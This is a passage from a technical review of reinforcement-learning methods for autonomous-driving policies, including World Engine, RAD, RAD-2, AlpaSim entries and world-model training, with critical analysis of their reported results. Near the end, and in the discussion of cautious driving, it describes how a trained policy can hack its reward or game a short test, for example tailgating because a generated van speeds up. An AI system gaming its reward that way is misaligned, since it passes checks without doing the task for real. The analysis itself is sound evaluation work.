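The result is still good evidence that open-loop training can improve one closed-loop skill, though it is less clear which part of the training was responsible. The AlpaSim scenes come from the same NVIDIA dataset as half of the training scenes, so the roads were somewhat familiar. But the policy's plans ended up 3 to 5 centimetres further from the human's on that dataset, so closer imitation there probably doesn't explain the improvement. The team tested different combinations of rewards only on the NAVSIM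 and Waymo scenes, not in AlpaSim.

### What a single plan leaves out

On the road, a policy makes a new plan several times a second and carries out only the beginning of each one. Suppose that in the cut-in it plans to hold its speed for half a second and then brake at 1.5 m/s². This plan is safe, because the car would match the van's speed with about four metres to spare. But if each new plan postpones braking again, the car never brakes. NAVSIM scores only the first of these plans.

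Training on such scores, like behaviour cloning, therefore gives the policy little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this and name closed-loop training as future work. NAVSIM-v2 partly addresses this by adding scenes in which the car starts shifted or turned from its recorded position (*Driving on Registers*, 2026). However, these preset errors may differ from the ones a policy would make.

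Recorded traffic can't respond to what the policy does. If the policy pulls out in front of another car, the recording doesn't show whether that driver would have braked or accelerated. A policy can therefore learn from these scores to avoid the paths other cars took, but not to influence or anticipate what other drivers do.

### How well the scores predict closed-loop driving

*NAVSIM* reports that its score agrees with closed-loop results much better than older open-loop measures do. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much NAVSIM scores and closed-loop results can still differ. Gao, Liu and colleagues ran several policies on NAVSIM and in three closed-loop simulators that render camera images from reconstructed scenes. Their own policy, also called Lao Siji, had trained on situations it reached by driving in AlpaSim.

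| | NAVSIM (PDM Score) | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

DrivoR has the highest NAVSIM score, only about a point below human drivers. In AlpaSim it scored zero in 217 of 433 scenes, mostly because it caused a collision, left the road or strayed from its route. Lao Siji scored five points lower on NAVSIM but had about 35 such failures. (The AlpaSim score here is progress relative to the human driver, with zero for a failed scene, so it is not comparable with the Qwen team's.)

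The comparison is somewhat unfair to DrivoR. Lao Siji and py123d_garage had both trained in AlpaSim, but the other four policies had never seen its rendered images, which partly explains their low scores. For this reason, and because six models are too few, Gao and colleagues do not calculate a rank correlation. Openpilot, the driver-assistance system from which they built Lao Siji, also used a rule-based speed controller. Without that controller, openpilot's AlpaSim score falls from 0.377 to 0.245.

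HUGSIM and Odyssey are a better check, because none of the policies trained in those simulators. The four policies without AlpaSim training rank in the same order in both as on NAVSIM, except that WA-JEPA moves above DrivoR. The open-loop score therefore gives some information about closed-loop driving. But it places Lao Siji and py123d_garage below AutoVLA, although both drive far better than AutoVLA in all three simulators.

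## World Engine: training on reconstructed and altered dangerous scenes

To train a camera-based policy on the consequences of its own plans, developers have to render what the cameras would record after the car leaves its recorded path. *World Engine*, a joint project of the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and other institutions, does this for scenes that the policy handles badly. It rebuilds each scene from the recording, alters the traffic, and uses reinforcement learning to train the policy on the results of its driving there. The team applied the method to a Huawei production system and to nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving. Only the nuPlan experiment separates the contributions of the method's parts.

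### Finding the scenes where the policy fails

Suppose one of the nuPlan recordings contains the cut-in. The team first pre-trained a policy by imitation on about half of the 103,288 training scenes. It then ran the policy on each of those scenes, moving a simulated car along the planned path while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. This first simulator contains only a map and the outlines of road users, so it needs little compute. If the policy plans to hold its speed, the simulated car hits the van after three seconds and the scene counts as a long-tail event. A scene also counts as one if the car leaves the road.

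The search found 5,340 such scenes, about one in ten, although the policy had already trained on the same recordings. The data release from OpenDriveLab (2026), the Hong Kong group behind the project, also has a folder of altered scenes labelled for progress, so the team may have included some scenes in which the policy was too timid.

Like NAVSIM's scoring, the search uses a single plan and traffic that can't react. It can therefore miss mistakes that build up over several plans, and it can flag collisions that real drivers would have prevented.

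Other work supports looking for a policy's own weak points. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes training a planner on dangerous scenes that target it specifically. On NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop benchmark, this training reduced one planner's collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% and another's from 37.5% to 19.2%. Training on dangerous scenes that targeted no particular planner lowered the first rate to 19.1% but did not lower the second, which was 38.8%.

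### Rebuilding the scene

The next step is 3D Gaussian splatting, which turns the recording into a scene that a computer can render from new viewpoints. The team uses a clip that runs from three seconds before the key moment to eight seconds after it, with ten images a second from each camera. The method represents everything in the clip as a large number of soft-edged ellipsoids, called Gaussians. Each has a position, an orientation, a size, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction.

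To render an image, the computer projects the Gaussians onto it and blends them from front to back. The colour of a pixel is

c = Σ cᵢ·αᵢ·Π(1 − αⱼ)

where cᵢ and αᵢ are the colour and opacity of the i-th Gaussian along the line of sight, and the product covers all those in front of it. If the nearest Gaussian belongs to the van and has an opacity of 0.8, it supplies 80% of the colour. One behind it with an opacity of 0.5 supplies 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. An optimiser adjusts the Gaussians until the rendered images match the recorded ones, and laser distance measurements help to put the surfaces at the right depth.

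The van's Gaussians are separate from those of the road and buildings, so developers can move the van and the camera independently. They can then render a view that isn't in the recording, from 12.5 metres behind the van at full closing speed.

In the team's closed-loop tests, rendering took about half a second for each decision, much less than the 3.8 seconds the policy needed to process the images.

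### Altering the traffic

The reconstruction contains one van that cuts in one way. To vary it, the team trained a diffusion model of traffic, which generates movements for everyone in the scene at once. During training, random noise partly covers the recorded positions, headings and speeds:

x_k = s_k·x₀ + σ_k·ε

Here x₀ is the recorded traffic, ε is the noise, and s_k and σ_k set how much of each is present at noise level k. The model learns to estimate the noise. To generate new traffic, it starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. The noise level can vary between vehicles and over time, so developers can hold the past and a chosen destination fixed while the model fills in the movement between them.

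The team chooses destinations in two ways:

- *Scenario copy* moves the endpoints of nearby road users, including the tested car, by less than a metre in a random direction. The van still cuts in, but along a slightly different path.
- *Intent attack* picks one of the vehicles nearest to the tested car and gives it a destination within a metre or two of the tested car's own. A lorry that kept to its lane in the recording may now merge into the car's path.

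Many raw samples from such models are useless because vehicles overlap or drive off the road. *World Engine* therefore corrects the traffic during generation by pushing overlapping vehicles apart, smoothing sudden accelerations and pulling stray vehicles back towards their lanes. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which *World Engine* cites, presents a more elaborate form of guidance. This method raised the share of valid scenes from 32% to 72% when the model generated traffic freely, and from 11% to 80% when vehicles had set destinations.

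Even with good guidance, a fifth or more of the scenes can be invalid, so the team also filters them. A controller follows each generated path to check that a vehicle could drive it. The team then discards scenes in which a vehicle leaves the road or a collision is unavoidable from the start. It stops generating variants of a scene after, for example, ten accepted variants or 30 failures in a row. If only 11% of attempts were valid, about a quarter of scenes would reach 30 failures in a row before they had ten variants, compared with almost none if 80% were valid.

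The collision check covers only the initial state of a variant, so a crash can still become unavoidable later. If the lorry pulls in one metre ahead and 5 metres per second slower, the car would have to brake at 12.5 m/s², more than an ordinary car can manage. Every attempt that stays in the lane would end in a crash, which would teach the policy little. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) guards against this by accepting a dangerous scene only if a path-planning program can find a safe way out by braking or steering.

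### Training on the hard moments

The policy now drives in the altered scenes and makes a new plan every half second from newly rendered images. The training data also include real driving:

p(τ) = (1 − m)·p_real(τ) + m·p_sim(τ)

Here τ is one stretch of driving, and m is the share of stretches that come from simulation. The rest are real, and are included so that the policy doesn't forget how to drive on ordinary roads. The KL penalty has the same purpose.

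The team keeps only the simulated frames in which the policy fails, nearly fails or drives very differently from a human. In the cut-in, these are the moments when the gap closes, not the steady lane-keeping before them. Leaving out ordinary frames reduces noise in the gradient. The team also weights each run by its quality, within upper and lower limits so that one strange run can't dominate an update. The reward is the one with safety gates for collisions and road departures.

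For the nuPlan experiment, the team generated 31,508 frames, or about six per long-tail scene. Post-training took 11 hours, compared with 179 hours for pre-training.

### The nuPlan experiment

The policy is small by current standards, with 58.3 million parameters. It receives images from eight cameras and chooses a path from a fixed set.

The team tested the policy on 288 scenes from recordings held out of training. They chose these scenes from a pool of 12,146 because baseline policies were likely to fail in them. Each run lasts four seconds, and the policy succeeds if it causes no collision and stays on the road. The other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule that keeps each vehicle in its lane and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead.

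The table compares the pre-trained policy with six versions of it, each trained further in a different way. Progress is relative to the human driver's. The last column is an open-loop score on ordinary scenes, which shows whether the policy has kept its existing skills.

| | Success | Progress | Closed-loop PDM Score | Open-loop PDM Score, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained policy | 73.66% | 46.71 | 60.98 | 85.64 |
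| Supervised fine-tuning, long-tail recordings | 74.51% | 47.59 | 61.87 | 87.50 |
| Post-training, ordinary recordings | 69.63% | 51.02 | 60.21 | 87.69 |
| Post-training, long-tail recordings | 73.35% | 51.86 | 62.78 | 88.51 |
| Post-training, synthetic replays | 87.20% | 32.49 | 63.22 | 82.61 |
| Post-training, interactive runs | 77.96% | 56.74 | 67.33 | 88.53 |
| Full method: interactive runs with altered traffic | 88.89% | 47.66 | 70.12 | 88.95 |

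With the full method, failures fell from about 76 to 32 out of 288 scenes. The counts are approximate because most of the reported percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of scenes. If the two results came from independent samples of 288 scenes, the gain of 15.2 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of about six points either way, so chance in the choice of scenes is not a plausible explanation. The margin doesn't account for differences between training runs, because the table gives only one figure for each method.

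The failure rate is still high. One failure in every nine four-second scenes is one failure per 36 seconds of driving, although these scenes are unusually dangerous.

### What interaction and altered traffic add

Post-training on recordings did not make the policy safer in closed loop. With ordinary recordings, the success rate fell by four points, which *World Engine* describes as harm. But chance could produce a difference of about seven points between two tests of this size, so the result shows only that ordinary recordings didn't clearly help. Long-tail recordings raised the policy's open-loop score on the dangerous test scenes, which rates its first plan, from 47.1 to 59.2, but did not change its success rate.

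Synthetic replays are rendered versions of the long-tail scenes. They repeat fixed behaviour and don't respond to the policy. Training on them raised the success rate to 87.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full method's. But the policy covered only a third of the distance that the human driver did and became worse in ordinary scenes, and the success rate reflects neither problem.

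Interactive runs, in which the policy drove through the scene and met the results of its own actions, had nearly the opposite effect. The policy made more progress than any other version and kept its ordinary skills. But its success rate was only 4.3 points higher than the pre-trained policy's, a difference that could be due to chance, and was clearly lower than with replays. Interaction alone seems to have done more to teach the policy to keep moving than to avoid crashes.

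Training on altered traffic then halved the failure rate, from 22% to 11%, a difference well outside the margin of error. This is good evidence that the variants help, particularly because the test traffic followed a different model from the diffusion model that generated the variants, so the policy had not merely learned the habits of that model's drivers. But progress fell from 56.7 to 47.7, and the PDM Score, which counts both failures and progress, rose by 2.8 points. With 288 scenes, that gain could be due to chance. Because both policies drove the same scenes, comparing them scene by scene might show whether it was.

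### How much of the gain is slower driving

Average progress is similar for the pre-trained policy and the full method, at 46.7 and 47.7. These averages include failed runs, and the pre-trained policy failed more often, so the full method could still make less progress in successful runs. The table contains enough information to estimate progress in those runs alone.

A failed run normally has a PDM Score of zero. Dividing the average score by the success rate therefore gives the average score of a successful run, which is 0.83 for the pre-trained policy. Even with full points for time margin and comfort, a score of 0.83 requires progress of at least (12 × 0.83 − 7)/5, or about 59%. Progress in the successful runs also can't be higher than 46.7/73.7, or 63%, which would mean that the failed runs contributed none. The same calculation gives these ranges for the other versions:

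| | Average score of a successful run | Progress in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained policy | 0.83 | 59–63% |
| Synthetic replays | 0.73 | 34–37% |
| Interactive runs | 0.86 | 67–73% |
| Full method | 0.79 | 49–54% |

The ranges are approximate because they ignore the partial credit for hitting a parked car. They still suggest that, in the scenes each policy survived, the full method's policy covered about ten percentage points less of the human's distance than the pre-trained policy did.

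Some of this could be harmless, because the full method passed about 44 more scenes than the pre-trained policy, and those scenes may have called for hard braking. But if it drove as far as before in the scenes the pre-trained policy already passed, it covered at most about 30% of the human's distance in the other 44. So either the car nearly stopped in most of those 44 scenes, or it also drove more slowly elsewhere.

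Slowing down is often the right response to danger, but a slower car also encounters less danger in a four-second test. If the car had been travelling 5 metres per second slower when the van pulled in, the gap would not have closed, and the policy would have passed the test even without detecting the van.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, observed a similar effect on NAVSIM, where plans also cover four seconds. They replaced a planner's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place, so the planner couldn't see the current traffic. It still scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras, partly because it drove more slowly and had fewer interactions. The same replacement hurt performance much more in two closed-loop benchmarks, so the finding may not fully apply to *World Engine*'s test. The comparison doesn't include a policy that brakes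 in every scene, which would show how many of the 288 scenes can be passed through caution alone.

The short test can also count a late collision as a success. Suppose the policy brakes for the van at 0.7 m/s², slightly less than it needs. The car would hit the van after 4.3 seconds, just after the run ends. The run would lose the points for time margin in the PDM Score, but the success rate would not change.

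Altered traffic could make a policy too cautious because attacks are far more common in training than on the road. For example, a lorry in the next lane might merge into the car's path. For a single step, braking to half the usual progress earns 0.79 in *World Engine*'s reward. Continuing earns 1 if the lorry stays in its lane and 0 if it merges and the car hits it, so braking is better when the chance of a collision exceeds 21%. If the lorry merges and causes a collision in half of the training variants, a policy that can't tell which lorries will merge should brake for all of them. On a road where one lorry in a thousand merges this way, nearly all of that braking would be unnecessary. The real recordings in the training mix counteract this, but *World Engine* doesn't test what proportion is enough.

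### Scenes chosen for failure, and one simulator for everything

Selecting test scenes for likely failure can exaggerate an improvement. When a policy narrowly fails a scene, almost any change to the policy may turn the failure into a success, and a test made up only of past failures has no successes that could turn into failures. The effect seems small here, because the pre-trained policy passed nearly three-quarters of the scenes, and three of the six training methods changed the policy without noticeably raising its success rate.

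A more serious gap is that the team ran the closed-loop test only on the dangerous scenes. The full method avoided about 44 failures there. If it also caused new failures in 0.4% of the other 11,858 scenes in the pool, the total number of failures would be no lower than before. Guan and Li found such losses with conventional reinforcement learning. *World Engine* includes precautions against them, and its open-loop score on ordinary scenes rose by 3.3 points. That is reassuring, but the long-tail recordings raised the same kind of score without reducing crashes.

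The closed-loop PDM Score shares most of its terms with the reward, so it is not an independent check. They differ slightly in that the reward requires a time margin of 1.0 second and the score 0.9, and the score measures progress against the human driver instead of a rule-based planner. The success rate is harder to exploit because a favourable weighting of terms can't prevent a simulated crash, although the car can still avoid one by hanging back.

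Training and testing also took place in the same simulator. The test scenes were new, but they used the same rendering method and the same model of the car's motion. A policy could learn to rely on some peculiarity of the rendered images, and this test would not reveal it.

Driving models often do much better in a familiar simulator. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 269 turns in three photorealistic simulators. Five had a home simulator, one on which their developers had trained them or reported results. They passed an average of 64% of the turns in their home simulator and 36% in the other two. Not all five had trained on their home simulator, so the difference may partly reflect developers choosing the model version that scored best there.

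*CriticalScenes* tests whether training on reconstructed dangerous scenes also helps in a second simulator. Theocharous and colleagues trained two planners on 100 scenes made with Gaussian splatting, each paired with a safe path to copy, then tested them in NeuroNCAP, which renders its images with a different method. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. UniAD's fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%, although training had reduced the distance between its plans and the safe path in unseen dangerous scenes from 17 metres to 2 metres, measured three seconds into the plan.

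Theocharous and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of paths, to which they had added evasive ones. Adding these paths without training made SparseDrive slightly worse, so the improvement came from learning when to use them. This was supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, but it shows that training in reconstructed scenes can help outside the simulator that produced them, and that training that helps one policy may not help another. *World Engine*'s nuPlan policy has not had a comparable test in a second simulator.

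### Ten times the data, or fourteen

*World Engine* also compares post-training with collecting more recordings. The team pre-trained policies on between 12.5% and 100% of the training scenes, and performance on dangerous scenes improved more slowly as the data grew. The policy pre-trained on half of the data and then given the full post-training did better than the one pre-trained on all of it without post-training.

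*World Engine* estimates by extrapolation that matching the closed-loop gain by pre-training alone would take about 10 times as much data. That number is in the main text, but a figure caption in the same paper puts it at about 14 times. The project page gives the higher number, and OpenDriveLab's data release gives the lower one.

Both estimates lie far outside the measured range. Ten times the base policy's data would be more than 500,000 scenes and 14 times would be more than 700,000, while the largest pre-training set had about 103,000. The estimates also depend heavily on the slope of the curve. If success rises by the same number of points each time the data doubles, gaining 15.2 points would take 10 times the data at 4.6 points per doubling, 14 times at 4.0 points, and 34 times at 3 points. A test of 288 scenes can't measure the slope precisely enough to tell these apart. If the curve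 continues to flatten, ordinary data might never be enough, however much is added.

The comparison also assumes that a company would collect its extra data without selecting it. The company can instead look for cut-ins in its fleet's driving and keep those recordings, an hour of which improves the policy more than many hours of empty motorway.

### Limits of reconstructed danger

The search can't find a kind of failure that nobody has recorded. An intent attack adds danger only to recorded scenes that the search has already selected. Theocharous and colleagues instead create collisions in ordinary recordings. From 53 scenes they made 188 usable dangerous ones, in which another vehicle crosses the car's path, approaches head-on or blocks the lane. This widens the range of vehicle conflicts, but it doesn't produce unfamiliar road layouts or new kinds of road user.

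Kashyap Chitta, a co-author of *World Engine*, writes in *World Modeling for Physical AI* (2026) that the traffic model contributes only to post-training, while imitation remains the main way to improve the policy. Developers therefore still have to collect and select enormous amounts of human driving data.

The rendered images are good near the recorded path and get worse as the car moves away from it. A car that brakes for the van stays on the recorded path and passes each point later. If it swerves onto the hard shoulder, its cameras move to places where the recording car never was, so the images may contain errors just when the policy has to steer precisely. The policy might therefore train on more accurate images when it learns to brake than when it learns to swerve.

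*World Engine* also acknowledges that its traffic model is weakest for pedestrians, cyclists and others who don't follow lanes. These are the people most likely to be hurt in a collision with a car. A copied scenario can shift a pedestrian's destination by a metre, but a realistic variant also needs the hesitation or sudden turn back that makes real pedestrians hard to predict.

The last limit is that the method can repair the original policy's failures but not yet the new ones that the repair introduces. In principle, the team could find those failures, rebuild the scenes and train again, but when it tried several rounds on the nuPlan policy, the policy tended to become unstable. The team suspects that 58.3 million parameters are too few to learn new corrections without disrupting old ones. SparseDrive had a similar problem within a single round of supervised training in *CriticalScenes*,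 where its closed-loop results were best after the second of five passes through the data and then declined. TakeVLA, by contrast, continued to improve over three rounds in CARLA. *World Engine* leaves open whether a larger model or stronger regularisation would make repeated rounds stable.

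## Other experiments in reconstructed or generated camera scenes

*World Engine*'s nuPlan result comes from one policy in one simulator. Other teams have used reinforcement learning to train camera-based policies in rendered scenes. Three report closed-loop collision rates with and without this training, and all three found fewer collisions with it. In some of this work, however, hand-written corrections and rules account for much of the improvement.

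### RAD: reinforcement learning alongside imitation

Gao and colleagues, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese driving-technology company Horizon Robotics, trained the RAD policy in scenes made with 3D Gaussian splatting. After pre-training it on 2,000 hours of human driving, they picked 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision and rebuilt each as a separate scene. They trained the policy in 3,968 of these scenes and kept the other 337 for testing. The surrounding traffic always repeats its recorded movements.

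Every half-second, the policy chooses one steering action and one speed action. The run ends with a penalty if the policy hits a moving road user, hits a static object, strays too far from the human driver's path, or points too far away from that path's direction. The algorithm attributes collisions with moving road users to the speed action, so a crash into the van teaches the policy to change its speed rather than steer around it. It attributes the other three events to the steering action.

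The team used PPO. If the car holds its speed and hits the van, PPO makes holding speed less probable, but the crash doesn't show whether braking or accelerating would have been better. Gao and colleagues therefore added correction terms that shift probability towards every slower action after a collision with something ahead, and towards every faster action after a collision from behind. Similar terms correct the steering.

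The team also alternated reinforcement learning with imitation of human recordings, usually with four reinforcement-learning steps for each imitation step.

| Training after pre-training | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.3% |
| Four reinforcement-learning steps per imitation step | 8.9% |
| Eight reinforcement-learning steps per imitation step | 12.5% |
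| Four to one, without the correction terms | 24.9% |
| Four to one, with the correction terms but without PPO | 18.7% |

Collisions fell from about 77 to 30 of the 337 scenes, far more than chance would explain. But PPO without the correction terms did no better than imitation, so the result supports combining reinforcement learning with hand-written advice about which way to correct. It gives little support to learning from the penalties alone.

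The evidence for the best mix is weaker. The difference between the four-to-one and eight-to-one mixes is about 12 scenes, which could be due to chance, and the team compared the mixes on the same scenes it used for the final result. The safer policy also drove less smoothly, with 14% more longitudinal jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) than the imitation-only version.

### RAD-2: learning to rank paths

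A path is a long list of positions, while a reward is a single number, so it is hard to tell from the reward which part of the path to change. *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the policy into two networks to avoid this problem. A generator, pre-trained on about 50,000 hours of human driving, proposes 32 paths. A discriminator scores each path from 0 to 1, and the car follows the highest-scoring path. Reinforcement learning trains only the discriminator, which has to learn to output only one number per path.

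The discriminator learns with a version of GRPO that compares four runs through the same scene. During training, the car keeps to a chosen path for eight steps before choosing again, because if it switched between braking and holding speed at every step, it would be hard to determine which choice had prevented a crash. The safety part of the reward depends only on the moment the car came closest to a collision, so careful driving in the rest of the run doesn't offset a near miss. The progress part is highest when the car travels 5–10% farther than a reference distance taken from the human's drive.

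A separate process corrects the generator. If one of its paths leads too close to a collision, the training program keeps the path's shape but shortens the distance the car covers along it. If the car is lagging and the road is clear, the program lengthens the distance. The generator then learns to copy the altered paths. This is supervised learning from a hand-written rule, although it uses situations the policy reached by its own driving.

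To make this training cheaper, the team built a simulator called BEV-Warp, which doesn't render images at all. Many driving models convert their camera images into a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the surroundings in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing that spot. BEV-Warp takes the grid from the recording and moves it to match the simulated car's position:

B = W(B_ref, P⁻¹·P_ref)

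Here B_ref is the recorded grid, P_ref is the recording car's position and heading at that moment, P is the simulated car's, and W shifts and rotates the grid. Suppose the simulated car has braked for the van and is now three metres behind where the recording car was. The simulator slides the grid three metres forward, and the van appears three metres further away. In one example, the model still located vehicles and lanes correctly after a shift of 10.7 metres forward and 2.4 metres sideways.

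The method works only for policies that use such a grid, and it assumes flat ground. The grid also contains only what the recording car's cameras captured, so a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry in the recording stays hidden even when the simulated car moves to a position from which the pedestrian should be visible.

The team tested the policy in BEV-Warp on 512 dangerous scenes and measured progress on another 512 chosen for slow or inefficient driving.

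| | Collisions | At-fault collisions | Average progress | Completed the full distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained generator | 53.3% | 26.4% | 97.0% | 51.6% |
| Generator with corrected speeds | 28.7% | 10.4% | 95.5% | 39.1% |
| The same, with further imitation | 40.3% | 19.7% | 97.3% | 52.7% |
| Original generator and trained discriminator | 33.7% | 16.6% | 98.7% | 72.8% |
| Full method | 23.4% | 9.2% | 98.8% | 73.6% |

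Training only the discriminator with reinforcement learning cut collisions by more than a third and improved progress. This is better evidence for reinforcement learning itself than RAD's ablation. Correcting the generator's speeds reduced collisions even more, but the car completed fewer routes. The full method has the advantages of both.

These progress figures don't show whether the car became slower in the dangerous scenes, because the team measured progress only in the other set of scenes. The gain depends on choosing the settings well. With eight runs per group instead of four, the full method's collision rate was 29.1%.

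Gao and colleagues ran a second test on 256 dangerous scenes with images rendered by Gaussian splatting, after training the discriminator on 1,044 other such scenes. The collision rate was 50.9% for the imitation-trained baseline, 28.1% for RAD and 25.0% for RAD-2. RAD-2's improvement over the baseline therefore isn't limited to shifted grids. RAD-2 collided in about eight fewer scenes than RAD, which is too small a difference to show that the newer method is safer.

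### AlpaSim, AlpaGym and Alpamayo

RAD and RAD-2 come from overlapping teams that built their own test scenes. Other groups, such as the Qwen team and Da Col and colleagues, use a shared simulator, NVIDIA's AlpaSim.

AlpaGym connects AlpaSim to a training program. It requests runs from the simulator, calculates their rewards, updates the policy and sends the new version back for more runs. These steps happen at the same time on different processors, so some runs come from a slightly older version of the policy than the one being updated. NVIDIA's guide explains how to train Alpamayo 1.5, a policy with 10 billion parameters, this way, but reports no change in collisions.

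NVIDIA does publish results for an earlier vision-language-action model in the series, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). In the cut-in, the model might write that it is slowing down because a van is entering its lane, and then plan its path. Supervised training teaches it to write such explanations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the quality of the explanation (as judged by a large reasoning model), agreement between the explanation and the planned action, and the quality of the path.

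The paper reports that reinforcement learning improved the quality of the model's explanations by 45% and their consistency with its actions by 37%. It also reports that, in closed-loop simulation, the complete model left the road 35% less often than a baseline that only plans paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters. But the explanations and the supervised training may also have contributed to that difference, so the comparison doesn't show how much safety reinforcement learning added.

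Better explanations don't necessarily make a car safer. A model that correctly explains why it is braking, and does brake, earns a high consistency score even if it brakes too late. Reinforcement learning also trains a different form of the path from the one the car follows. During training the model represents its path as discrete tokens, but on the road a separate decoder, guided by the explanation, generates the path.

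### Two entries to the AlpaSim challenge

In 2026 NVIDIA ran a competition for policies that drive in AlpaSim. Other road users in the competition's scenes repeat their recorded movements. Two technical reports from November describe very different ways to prepare for the competition.

*AXE*, from a laboratory at the Korean university KAIST, used PPO. AlpaSim normally asks for a decision ten times a second, but the team trained at two decisions a second to save rendering time and to make it easier to trace a crash back to its cause. In the cut-in, the gap shrinks by 2.5 metres between two such decisions. The reward at each step is

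r = C·A − K − T

where C is route completion, A measures how well the car keeps to its intended line, K is a penalty for being one to four metres to the side of it, and T is 1 if the car collides, leaves the road or crosses a boundary, and 0 otherwise. All four terms lie between 0 and 1.

A violation also ends the run, which at *AXE*'s discount of 4.9% per step can cost up to about 20 points of future reward.

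The policy first drove through each of 2,202 scenes 12 times. It then continued with the 894 scenes where it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, because it could learn little from scenes that always ended the same way. Results in *RAD-2* support a similar selection. Discarding scenes where all runs scored about the same raised the share of full-distance drives from 66% to 73%, though the collision rate stayed at 34%.

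*AXE* gives no results for the policy before and after reinforcement learning, so it describes a workable method but does not show that it improved safety. *AXE* also states that the policy can drive through a red light, because the labels used to train its planner did not take traffic lights into account.

Lao Siji came third in the competition without using reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues at Southeast University in Nanjing adapted openpilot, which can keep its lane and follow another car but can't turn at junctions. They let the policy drive in AlpaSim and collected the situations it reached, as in DAgger. A program with access to the map then supplied the correct path for each one. If the car was 1.2 metres too far out in a bend, for example, the program drew a smooth path back to the intended line over two to three seconds. It supplied no target that would slow the car down.

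On the team's 433 AlpaSim test scenes, training on human recordings alone gave an average score of 0.766, and five rounds of driving and correction raised it to about 0.907. Failures from poor steering fell from 56 scenes to 16. Removing the self-correction samples from the final training lowered the score by 0.117, which was most of the gain.

There were 15 at-fault front collisions before the five rounds and 15 after them. The car avoids most such collisions because a rule limits its speed according to openpilot's estimate of the vehicle ahead. When the team removed this rule, front collisions rose to 76. In the cut-in, the car would therefore brake because of the rule, and the new training would contribute almost nothing.

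Lao Siji shows that a policy can learn to correct its steering in reconstructed scenes without reinforcement learning, using about 34 GPU-hours for driving and training. The team did not try to teach emergency braking, so the result is not evidence that supervised corrections could teach it.

### Learning in generated worlds

A world model generates new video instead of reconstructing a recorded scene. It learns from large amounts of recorded video how scenes change, and then predicts what the cameras would record after each of the car's actions. It can produce views that no camera recorded, but nothing guarantees that the events in them are physically possible.

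The car company Xiaomi used such a model for reinforcement learning. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the policy plans a path, a conventional vehicle model calculates where the car would go, and the world model generates the next images. PPO then improves the policy. The reward adds up terms for progress, staying on the road, comfort, collisions and time margin. The time-margin term is

−max(0, min(1, (3 − t)/1.5))

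where t is the shortest time to a collision in seconds. In the cut-in, the penalty starts as soon as the van is less than three seconds away. It reaches a third of its maximum after half a second of delay and the full amount at 1.5 seconds. This gives the policy an earlier and more gradual warning than *World Engine*'s threshold of one second.

The team tested its policy on 1,000 NAVSIM scenes simulated by the same world model. ST-JEPA, one of the two policies it was based on, collided in 12 scenes (1.2%) and the new policy in four (0.4%), a difference barely larger than chance could produce. Progress was about the same, at 84.7% and 84.5%, and the average shortest time to a collision rose from 0.61 to 0.74 seconds.

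Some of the improvement may reflect unrealistic traffic. The world model takes the positions of other road users as input and does not predict how they would respond. In one published example, ST-JEPA waits behind a parked vehicle and is hit from behind by another car, while the newly trained policy pulls out and passes the parked vehicle. A real driver would probably have stopped behind the waiting car. A policy trained with such traffic can learn that waiting is dangerous.

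In *CausalDrive*, Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to make other road users react to the policy's car. Their world model receives one image from the front camera, the path of the policy's car and a text description of how people drive. From these, it predicts what the other road users do. If the description is "polite", for example, a car in the next lane may slow down to let the policy's car in.

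The team tested this by having the car cut in aggressively. Other vehicles gave way in 82% of cases, compared with 12.5% in an older world model and none in log replay, where vehicles can't react. The remaining 18% ended in what the team calls false collisions. But more yielding isn't always more realistic, because real drivers sometimes refuse to make room. A policy trained only among drivers who always yield can learn to push in and rely on others to brake.

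Yan and colleagues then used the world model for reinforcement learning. The policy's NAVSIM score rose from 88.1 to 90.7. Within that score, the collision term rose from 98.2 to 98.7 and the road term from 96.2 to 98.2. NAVSIM uses real camera images, so the policy hadn't merely learned the peculiarities of generated video. But NAVSIM scores a single plan in traffic that can't react, so the result doesn't show whether practicing in traffic that reacts taught the policy to deal with other drivers. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* gained almost exactly as much with open-loop training.

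### Learning from invented physics

Errors in a generated world give the policy new ways to hack its reward. For example, if the van in the generated video tends to speed up whenever the policy's car gets very close, the policy would earn a high reward for tailgating.

How much a policy can exploit such an error depends on how the developers calculate the reward. Xiaomi checks for collisions using the positions and outlines of the vehicles, so a van that fades out of the video still counts as an obstacle. *CausalDrive* instead uses a network that derives the reward from the generated video, so if the van fades out, the penalty for hitting it may disappear too.

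Crashes are the hardest events to generate correctly, because real recordings contain few of them. Xiaomi's training data includes 5.4 million samples of driving, but only about 78,000 samples meant to teach crashes and other rare physical events. Of these, 37,000 came from conventional simulators and 29,000 from other video generators. The model therefore learns about crashes partly from the output of software that may itself be wrong.

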